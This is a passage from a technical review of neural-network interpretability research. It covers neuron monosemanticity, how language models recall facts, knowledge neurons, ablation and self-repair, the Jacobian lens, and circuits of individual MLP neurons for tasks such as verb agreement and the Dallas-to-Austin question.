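Cammarata checked some fairly small sets of neurons more closely, looking only at strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. The essay includes an overall score mainly because early reviewers felt they had no reference point without one, and Cammarata describes the score as a rough guide.

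It is unclear how much of the striking change since 2023 comes from the models, because the earlier scores used different networks, tools and definitions of an interpretable neuron. A separate test points the same way, though. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

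### What counts as one job

Much of the disagreement is about how closely two things must be related to count as one. Gurnee and colleagues noted in 2023 that whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what counts as a single feature. Cammarata agrees that the 90% figure would change with the definition, for example depending on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one feature, but thinks the choice of definition matters little.

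Critics have reason to think it matters more than that, because a person who looks hard enough can find a link between many pairs of topics. The "do it yourself" neuron counts as having a single function only if one accepts the chain from "iy". A safeguard would be to fix a rule for relatedness in advance and also apply it to randomly matched texts. If many random pairs passed, the 90% would mean little. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues does compare neurons with random directions.

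Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In the summary of the MIT Technology Review interview, Nanda calls the work interesting but says it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

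Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A list of what every neuron responds to would not show how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

### Which texts the audits used

Another objection takes up the old problem of datasets. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that fits only ordinary text would miss the cases that matter most. The post proposes several harder tests:

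- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- glitch tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize in later training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also suggests a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt would.

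In mixture-of-experts models, a part called the router chooses which experts process each token, so a neuron in an expert processes only the tokens sent to that expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that these neurons look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them.

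To find out how much of this selectivity came from the sorting, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from dividing up the text, which makes any neuron seem to respond to a narrower range of things.

This objection can't explain the result for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. inneratom-ai also hasn't run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in Goodfire's companion paper. That model's choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim directly with a labeling study.

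### Superposition outside the neurons

A transformer could use superposition without most of its neurons responding to unrelated things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer uses superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

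Another is that the stream has much more need of compression. GPT-2 small, for example, has 48 neurons for each of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the neurons' write vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a single meaning. Linsefors also points to VPD, a method for breaking a model's parameters into subcomponents, which found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons.

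Overlap in the stream also makes circuits harder to trace from the weights. Researchers can multiply one neuron's write vector by a later neuron's input vectors to see how strongly the first affects the second. Many write vectors share the same dimensions, so some of these products will be large by accident. Turner and colleagues call these accidental connections interference weights, and explain that they can link two parts of a model that are never active together. Even if the neurons were clean, a circuit drawn from the weights alone could therefore contain connections that the model doesn't use.

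The superposition hypothesis also assumes that a vector's direction has a fixed meaning and that its length shows how strongly the feature is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

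Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiment shows that the effects are possible but not how often they occur in normal use. Still, a neuron also adds a vector with a fixed direction and varying length, so a description of what it does at high activation may not hold at low activation.

Cammarata says that the finding is not a full solution and that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. The 90% figure concerns how many meanings a neuron has. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the model could still spread a single fact over hundreds of neurons.

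## Facts spread over many neurons

Factual recall is a good test of whether single neurons store what a model has learned. The capital of France can't be inferred from the prompt, so the model's answer has to come from its weights. If one neuron stored this fact, ablating it would stop the model from recalling that the capital is Paris and leave everything else intact. Researchers have looked for such neurons since 2021 and have found many that influence the recall of particular facts, but few facts that depend on a single neuron.

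### Neurons as entries in a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms "key" and "value" to the search for facts. It compares each neuron in an MLP block, also called a feed-forward layer, to an entry in a memory. The key is the neuron's input vector, which determines which texts activate it. The value is the neuron's write vector, which it then adds to the residual stream. ROME uses "key" for a whole block's activations and "value" for the block's output.

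Geva and colleagues tested the comparison on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They took ten random neurons from each layer and asked people to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The fragments tended to share wording in the lower layers, such as the same last word, and a topic in the upper layers.

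The values were harder to match to the keys. Geva and colleagues scored each write vector against the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and checked whether the top token was the word that came after the text fragment that activated the neuron most. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is thousands of times the rate expected by chance but still a small minority.

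The study that first compared feed-forward layers to memories also compared each layer's overall prediction with those of its neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. So even in that study, a layer usually combined many neurons to reach its prediction.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) searched for the neurons behind specific facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each fact, they:

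1. scored every neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of the correct answer
2. kept the neurons whose scores exceeded a threshold
3. repeated this for several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that recurred

The last step removed neurons that respond to a particular phrasing, leaving about four neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

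Four neurons out of 36,864 are very few to have such an effect, but the 29% reduction is relative. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, the reduction lowers it to about 0.43, and "Dublin" probably remains the top answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection, among others, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Changing the selected neurons shifted probabilities but often left the model's choice of word unchanged. They also applied the method to grammar, such as whether a noun after "this" or "these" should be singular or plural, and found neurons that behaved in much the same way. Nobody would say that these grammar neurons store facts about the world, so finding a small set of influential neurons isn't enough to show that those neurons store knowledge.

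Niu and colleagues also question whether the weights store knowledge. A model that has really learned a new capital for Canada should also change its answer when asked which country the city is the capital of, or when the question uses a synonym. Edits to MLP weights, including ROME's, often failed such tests. They concluded that the weights store complex patterns, some grammatical and some about meaning, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

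### Do these neurons store facts or adjust predictions?

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and argues that so-called knowledge neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small don't store facts at all. Balogh had already identified 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons as a "routing" circuit, meaning that they track whether the current prediction needs correcting (this is unrelated to the routers in mixture-of-experts models). Some push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and others suppress unsuitable candidates.

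Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to this block on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. Three tests followed:

| Test | Expected if the neurons store facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the neurons for different facts | Mostly different neurons | Eight of the routing neurons each recurred in 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts |
| Set the 20 neurons to zero | The correct answer becomes less likely | Its probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average |
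| Copy their activations from one country's prompt to another's | The other country's capital becomes more likely | No change in any of five pairs |

On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to the routing circuit, whereas a random 20 would include about 0.2. Balogh concedes that this comparison is too generous, because any method for finding influential neurons will favor the routing neurons. The same neurons also recur from fact to fact, which is better evidence.

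The second result is the most surprising, because removing neurons with high positive scores should make the answer *less* likely. Dai and colleagues' score changes only one neuron's activation along the path, so with enough steps it equals how much the answer's probability drops when that neuron is set to zero. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly when they are set to zero together, or the ranking also included neurons with large negative effects, which Dai and colleagues would not have called knowledge neurons.

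In another experiment, Balogh added up the contributions of the block's other 3,040 or so neurons on 160 prompts to see whether together they produced the answer. The answer ranked among the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. When the answer was the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The block mostly strengthened or weakened answers that attention had already brought to the last position.

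These results are weak evidence about where the model stores facts, because the last block is unlikely to store them. Meng and colleagues placed the recall of facts in the middle layers, before attention carries them to the end of the prompt. A fact that reaches the last block through attention could have come from neurons in earlier layers. Balogh accepts that middle blocks promote correct answers and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Balogh also reinterprets ROME as a change to routing, but ROME edits middle layers, which Balogh studied in less detail than the last block.

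The routing account also has limits, since setting the 20 routing neurons that correct predictions to zero raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.1%. Balogh describes the circuit as a readable summary of what the block does rather than the cause of it. Still, the study shows why a high attribution score is not evidence that a neuron stores a fact. A neuron that makes "the" more likely affects the probability of every factual answer that competes with "the".

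### Looking up an athlete's sport

If the lookup happens earlier, researchers could try to follow it neuron by neuron. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this in *Fact Finding* (2023). They chose a narrow kind of fact, which of three sports an athlete plays, and studied about 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B identifies correctly.

The analysis succeeded at the level of blocks. The first layers combine the tokens of the name. By about layer 6, a linear classifier can read the sport from the residual stream at the last token of the name, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. Most of the lookup therefore happens in the MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6, which contain 5 × 10,240 = 51,200 neurons.

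The lookup needs neurons because the model can't process a name one token at a time. Suppose Alex Reed and Sam Cole play basketball, while Alex Cole and Sam Reed play baseball. If each first name and each surname added a fixed amount to a "basketball" score, the two pairs of players would have the same total score, since both pairs contain the same four names. The basketball players therefore could not both score higher than both baseball players. Separating them requires a response to the combination of first name and surname, and in these layers the MLP neurons' nonlinearity provides that response.

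Nanda and colleagues could not find out how the 51,200 neurons do this. Their tests counted against the simplest explanation, that individual neurons recognize particular combinations of name tokens and directly add the right sport. They suggested, but did not confirm, that the early blocks scramble the tokens into a distinctive code for each name, much as a hash function does, and that later blocks look up the sport from the code.

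They also suggested why the attempt may have been bound to fail. To compare two years, a model can use meaningful intermediate results, such as the decade each year belongs to. But an athlete's sport is nearly arbitrary given their name, so the model has to memorize it. Any code that distinguishes the athletes is enough for this, so training need not make the intermediate steps meaningful.

That argument applies most strongly to arbitrary facts. Other facts have structure that a model can reuse. Linsefors, who doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition, asks how a model could then store more facts than it has neurons. Reuse may be part of the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described one such pattern in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). When a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, some parts of the model promote things associated with the Colosseum, and others promote countries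 in general. Neither is enough to give the answer alone, but both promote "Italy".

Suppose a model has 100 neurons that each promote words associated with one country, and 50 that each promote one type of answer, such as capitals, currencies or languages. Activating the neurons for France and for capitals gives "Paris" twice the support of any other word. These 150 neurons can produce 100 × 50 = 5,000 facts. Each neuron's role is easy to describe, but no single neuron holds a whole fact, and ablating the neuron for France would affect all 50 facts about France.

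### When later units make up for a loss

Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, other attention heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in factual recall and called it *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated a whole attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduced the score of the leading token, reduced it less after an ablation.

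This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its redundancy. Dropout is a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

A small example shows how compensation distorts the results. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival is the sum of three contributions. The rest of the network contributes 1, neuron A contributes 3, and neuron B, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing if the lead is below 3:

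| Ablated | Lead before neuron B | Added by neuron B | Final lead | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | |
| Neuron A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron A provides three quarters of the lead, but ablating it reduces the lead by only a quarter. Neuron B appears to do nothing because it is inactive on this prompt until neuron A is ablated. Only ablating both shows how much depends on them. A small effect from ablating one neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron was idle.

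Neuron A's score also depends on the attribution method. Attribution from a single gradient would give it a score of 3, because neuron B doesn't respond when a lead of 4 changes slightly. Integrated gradients would give 1, matching the ablation. Both scores are correct, but the first is what neuron A contributes in normal use and the second is what the model loses without it.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so their result doesn't show how often single neurons have backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found two mechanisms of repair. Some of the repair came from small sets of neurons that stopped suppressing the answer. Some came from the normalization before the unembedding, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one contribution usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies the others. This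 could offset up to 30% of a component's direct effect without any neuron having been trained to serve as a backup.

### The Jacobian lens

Given these problems with ablation, it helps to know what a neuron contributes as well as what happens without it. The logit lens is a quick way to estimate that contribution, but it misses indirect effects. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

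A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it gives the change in each entry of the final residual stream for a slight change in each entry of the stream at an earlier layer. The researchers computed it from every token position to that position and all later ones, on 1,000 prompts, and averaged the results into one matrix J for each layer. To read a vector v from that layer, they multiply it by J and then apply the unembedding U:

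token scores = U·J·v

(When they read a whole residual stream, they also normalize J·v first.) The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce now or later in the text.

As an example, take a stream with two entries, where the unembedding reads the first as the score for "Gospel" and the second as the score for "John". A neuron has the write vector (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "Gospel" 1 and "John" 0. Suppose that in half of all contexts a later layer takes the first entry, multiplies it by 4 and adds the result to the second, and that in the other half it does nothing. The average Jacobian is then

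J = [1 0; 2 1], and J·(1, 0) = (1, 2)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The J-lens puts "John" first, because it includes what later layers usually do with the neuron's output.

The lens suits neurons well because each neuron's write vector is fixed, so one list of tokens describes every positive activation and the reversed list describes every negative one. After computing J once for a layer, a researcher can read all of that layer's neurons without running the model again.

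The average can also hide a neuron's effects. If the later layer in the example *subtracted* four times the first entry in the other half of contexts, the two effects would cancel and "John" would score 0, although the neuron strongly affects that token every time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes the related problem that a Jacobian describes the response to small changes near one point, while the lens averages over many prompts and positions. A neuron with a large activation may have an effect that the response to small changes would not predict.

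Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did.

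The lens describes everything in single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several tokens to express. It is also useful only in some layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts this range at roughly 38 to 92% of the model's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before that range the tokens are mostly noise, and after it they only repeat the model's next output. In a 32-layer model, the same range would run from about layer 12 to layer 29.

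### One word for two facts

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used the J-lens to reconsider three reasons for rejecting neurons as the unit of explanation: they respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change between layers, and facts seem to involve too many neurons. They judged neurons by their values, the vectors neurons add to the residual stream, whereas earlier work had mostly used keys, the texts that activate neurons. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

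Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the same name, "John", for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who looked only at its inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, because password cracking and the Gospels have nothing in common.

The neuron supplies a word that both facts need, but it doesn't store either fact in the sense Dai and colleagues meant. Ablating it to remove the model's knowledge of the hacking tool would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines when the neuron is active but the vector it adds stays the same.

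Their first finding is that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, doing so in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, a neuron whose write vector promoted both "John" and "tractor" would be a problem for a circuit, because it would push the model towards tractors whenever it helped with a fact about John.

The figure depends partly on what the lens can detect. The paper that introduced the J-lens reports that most of a model's features lie outside the set of directions the lens describes well. If a neuron added "John" along with information that is never expressed in words, such as a token's position in a line, the neuron's list of tokens might show only "John".

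### The same vector at different layers

The second finding is about whether neurons in different layers can be compared directly. Several studies had suggested that each layer represents information differently, so the same vector might mean "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20. Comparing neurons from two layers would then require translating between those layers.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers use different representations by taking a neuron's output and adding it at a different layer. The moved vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that those layers use similar representations.

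The design of a transformer makes this plausible. A vector added in layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it, so the blocks in layers 11 and 20 can both receive it in the same form. If the model changed its representations at every layer, it would have to keep rewriting what was already in the stream.

This can be true even though the J-lens is partly meant to correct for changes between layers, if most layers represent things in the same way and the model converts that representation to output tokens near the end. A vector would then mean the same thing in layers 12 and 20, and both layers would need a similar correction before the unembedding could decode it.

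When layers share a representation, a researcher studying a circuit can find one neuron that adds "John" and then search every layer for others with similar write vectors. This helps find backups if the model has any.

### Many neurons, but related ones

Third, Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model gave a wrong answer. As in the earlier work, a typical fact depended on more than a handful of neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several separate paths to the answer.

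The number of neurons that must be ablated before a model gets a fact wrong depends on how far ahead the correct answer is. Suppose 20 neurons each add 0.3 to its lead, other parts of the model subtract 2, and the final lead is 4. Ablating one neuron reduces the lead only to 3.7. The answer changes only after 14 of the 20 are ablated, or more if other neurons compensate. All 20 may have obvious roles, such as promoting "John", biblical names or authors, even though each has little effect alone.

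This also explains why Dai and colleagues found about four neurons per fact while Shone and Dunlap needed many. Lowering the probability of an answer by 29% is much easier than making a model give a different one. The two studies also used different kinds of model.

"Related" is a loose standard, because on a prompt about the fourth Gospel, many of the active neurons will have something to do with religion whether or not they help to produce "John". Switching off the selected neurons partly guards against this by showing that the set as a whole matters, but it doesn't show that each neuron does. A stricter test would compare the selected neurons with others that are equally active on the same prompt but don't affect the answer.

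*Fact Finding* and the new results mostly concern different steps, so they may not conflict, even though the neurons behind facts were unreadable in the first and readable in the second. Nanda and colleagues studied how neurons in layers 2 to 6 get from an athlete's name to a sport. Those layers probably lie below the range where the J-lens works well. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, where most of the computation is done and the model only has to turn the result into a word.

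Researchers also can't tell from a write vector why a neuron is active. The lens shows that neuron 2760 adds "John", but not why its activation is large after a question about the fourth Gospel and small after one about the third. That depends on its gate and up vectors, and on what earlier heads and neurons added to the stream. To explain it, researchers have to trace the connections from one neuron to the next.

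## Circuits built from single neurons

Tracing the connections between single neurons is practical only if few neurons matter for a given behavior. In 2024, the best comparison suggested that circuits of neurons would need to be much larger than circuits of learned features. Work from 2026 reached a different conclusion, mostly because it defined neurons differently.

### The comparison that favored learned features

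Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. They traced each circuit twice, first using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as nodes and then using neurons. SAEs are networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features. Both times, they scored the nodes with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest.

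Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The gap in completeness was similar, as ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret.

Marks and colleagues defined "neuron" broadly in a footnote, as any direction aligned with the axes of a vector, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". Their neurons were single entries of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, none of which has a privileged basis. They did not include the activations inside the MLP blocks.

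Comparing circuits by their number of nodes also favored the features. An SAE reproduces a vector imperfectly, and the part it missed made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues added this error to the circuit as a node. They cautioned that an error node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, because it contains a whole vector but counts as one node. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the feature circuits performed much worse.

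### Activations instead of block outputs

Arora and colleagues returned to this benchmark in a study released in January 2026 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four types of sentence:

| Type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
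| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each prompt has a partner in which the relevant noun changes between singular and plural, so the right and wrong verbs swap places. For each type of sentence, the researchers found and tested circuits as follows:

1. Score every node on 300 pairs of prompts and average the scores.
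2. Keep the k nodes with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. Measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs, using mean ablation.
4. Repeat for different values of k.

The first comparison kept integrated gradients as the scoring method and changed only the nodes. Circuits built from the activations inside MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the blocks' outputs, even though there are more activations to choose from. Each block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output entries. The difference was also about a factor of 100 in Gemma 2 2B.

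The write vector explains why output entries do so badly. Suppose one neuron helps to choose "have", and its write vector spreads this effect evenly over all 4,096 entries. A circuit of output entries then needs 2,048 nodes to keep half of the effect, while a circuit of activations keeps all of it with one node. The real difference is smaller because many neurons write to the same entries, so one entry can carry part of the effect of several neurons.

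The distribution of scores fits this explanation. The activations had more outliers, so it took fewer nodes to reach the same total effect. High-scoring activations also came from throughout the model, while high-scoring output entries came mostly from the last two layers.

Learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than activations did. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing how they scored the nodes.

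### How RelP assigns credit

Attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient. *RelP* keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. The forward pass, and therefore the model's predictions, stay the same. The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs in shares that sum to that output.

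| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Treat the number that the stream is divided by as a constant |
| SiLU, z × 1/(1+e^(−z)) | Treat the factor 1/(1+e^(−z)) as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the weights on each position as constants |
| Product of the gate and up values | Halve the gradient |

The rule for normalization treats the divisor as a constant, which prevents credit from disappearing. With an ordinary gradient, the entries' credits add up to zero, because doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalized vector unchanged. For example, normalizing (3, 4) divides both entries by 3.54, so the first becomes 0.85. An ordinary gradient assigns a credit of +0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4. With a constant divisor, the 3 gets the full 0.85.

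The halving prevents the opposite problem. Neuron 1 in the toy block from earlier has the activation SiLU(x₁) × x₂, which is 1.76 when x = (2, 1). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives these credits:

| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
| SiLU factor constant | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| SiLU factor constant, gradient halved | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

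Only the last row adds up to the neuron's activation. Without the halving, every gated MLP block along a path would double the path's score, so the score of a path through five blocks would be multiplied by 32.

RelP divides the activation of 1.76 equally between x₁ and x₂, the two inputs that jointly produced it. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole activation, so these credits do not predict the effects of ablation.

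RelP's scores can be much closer to the results of real patching than attribution patching's scores are. On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching for MLP outputs was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP also needs only one backward pass.

RelP has drawbacks too. Researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so a neuron's score includes its effect on the information a head moves, but not its effect on where the head attends. A neuron whose only role is to direct attention will get a score of zero.

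### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

With both changes, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those in Llama 3.1 8B even when counting neurons at only one token position. These circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features for the MLP outputs, although the feature circuits could also include SAE error nodes.

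The choice of nodes seems to have mattered more than the scoring method. *RelP* repeats the comparison on Pythia-70M, using Marks and colleagues' broad definition of neurons. Even with the better scores, explaining half of the behavior took about 1,500 neurons.

The figures of 1,500 and 200 are not directly comparable, though, because they come from different models, and Pythia-70M has no gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model represent more features while using few neurons at a time. If so, circuits built from activations might be less compact in Pythia-70M than in Llama.

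The circuits also cover different parts of the model. Marks and colleagues included attention outputs and the residual stream, but the 200 neurons are all in MLP blocks. The researchers left the attention heads running when they ablated the other neurons, so the scores measure how few MLP neurons the model needs when all its heads are available. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit had the reverse limitation, because they left all the MLP blocks running.

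The neurons in these circuits often have roles that make sense for the task. Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit of 500 nodes for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", many of the important neurons were in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the last few layers and related to the form of the verb. In several languages, one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns and one in layer 29 is active before forms of "be".

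This division of labor requires the model to move information from "secretaries" to "cars". Only attention heads can do that, so an explanation made entirely of MLP neurons leaves out a necessary step.

Researchers often can't construct pairs of contrasting prompts for real text, so Arora and colleagues also tested scoring each neuron against an activation of zero instead. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. However, the test sentences followed the same templates as before.

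### Connecting the neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how they influence one another, so Arora and colleagues also score the edges between them. For each edge, they use the same modified backward pass to find how much of the later neuron's activation comes from the earlier one, then multiply this share by the later neuron's own contribution to the output.

For example, suppose a "Texas" neuron has an activation of 2.0, and a neuron that responds to "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of that 2.0, or 30%. If the "Texas" neuron contributes 1.5 to the output measure, the edge between the two neurons gets a score of 30% of 1.5, or 0.45.

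The backward pass can include or exclude routes through other MLP neurons. Excluding them worked better in the tests, which makes sense because the graph already represents those routes with other edges.

The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and reached more than 80% faithfulness while keeping about 10% of the possible edges. That still leaves tens of thousands of edges, far too many for a person to read. An edge between two token positions also passes through attention heads that the graph doesn't show.

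### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether a neuron circuit can reveal steps of reasoning, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had found these steps in one of the company's models using cross-layer transcoders, another source of learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

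They used RelP to measure each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept neurons that supplied at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons. Using existing automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
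| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Text about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The order in which the neurons appear across layers roughly fits the chain of reasoning. Neurons for Dallas are active in the early layers, and neurons that promote "Austin" are in the last layers.

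The researchers then tested each group by steering it, multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". The new answers also fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

These interventions are stronger than ablation. Multiplying an activation by 4 or −4 may push it well outside its normal range, and the researchers chose the multiplier for each group separately. The results therefore show that the groups can control the answer in the expected way, but not how much each group normally contributes.

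### One neuron for all the capitals

One neuron in the "Say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. The relevant activations are negative. Its automatic description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals.

Arora and colleagues multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Changing knowledge neurons, by contrast, often left the answer the same.

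Neuron 8079 works across many states, so it seems to represent the type of answer the question calls for. It doesn't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Here, the "Texas" neurons supply the subject and neuron 8079 supplies the type of answer, which resembles the pattern in *Summing Up the Facts*.

### What the hand-picked circuit leaves out

The 23 neurons are the easiest part of the circuit to understand, because the researchers selected them for their descriptions. The other 234 neurons make up 91% of the circuit. Some may have equally clear roles that the automatic descriptions missed, but the case study doesn't show that the whole circuit is readable.

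Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand before choosing the 257. Those 12 appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, so they revealed little about any particular task, but they may still be necessary for the answer. A circuit without them describes what is specific to the question better than it describes everything the model needs to answer it.

The choice of output measure similarly affects which neurons were included. A neuron that raises all five of the top logits equally gets a high score, even though it doesn't help the model choose among those five answers.

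It is also unclear how far the results extend. Agreement and state capitals are simple tasks with short answers, and the researchers knew in advance which intermediate steps to look for. For a less familiar behavior, they would have had to identify the roles of hundreds of neurons without a published circuit to guide them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

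### Finding neurons by when they matter

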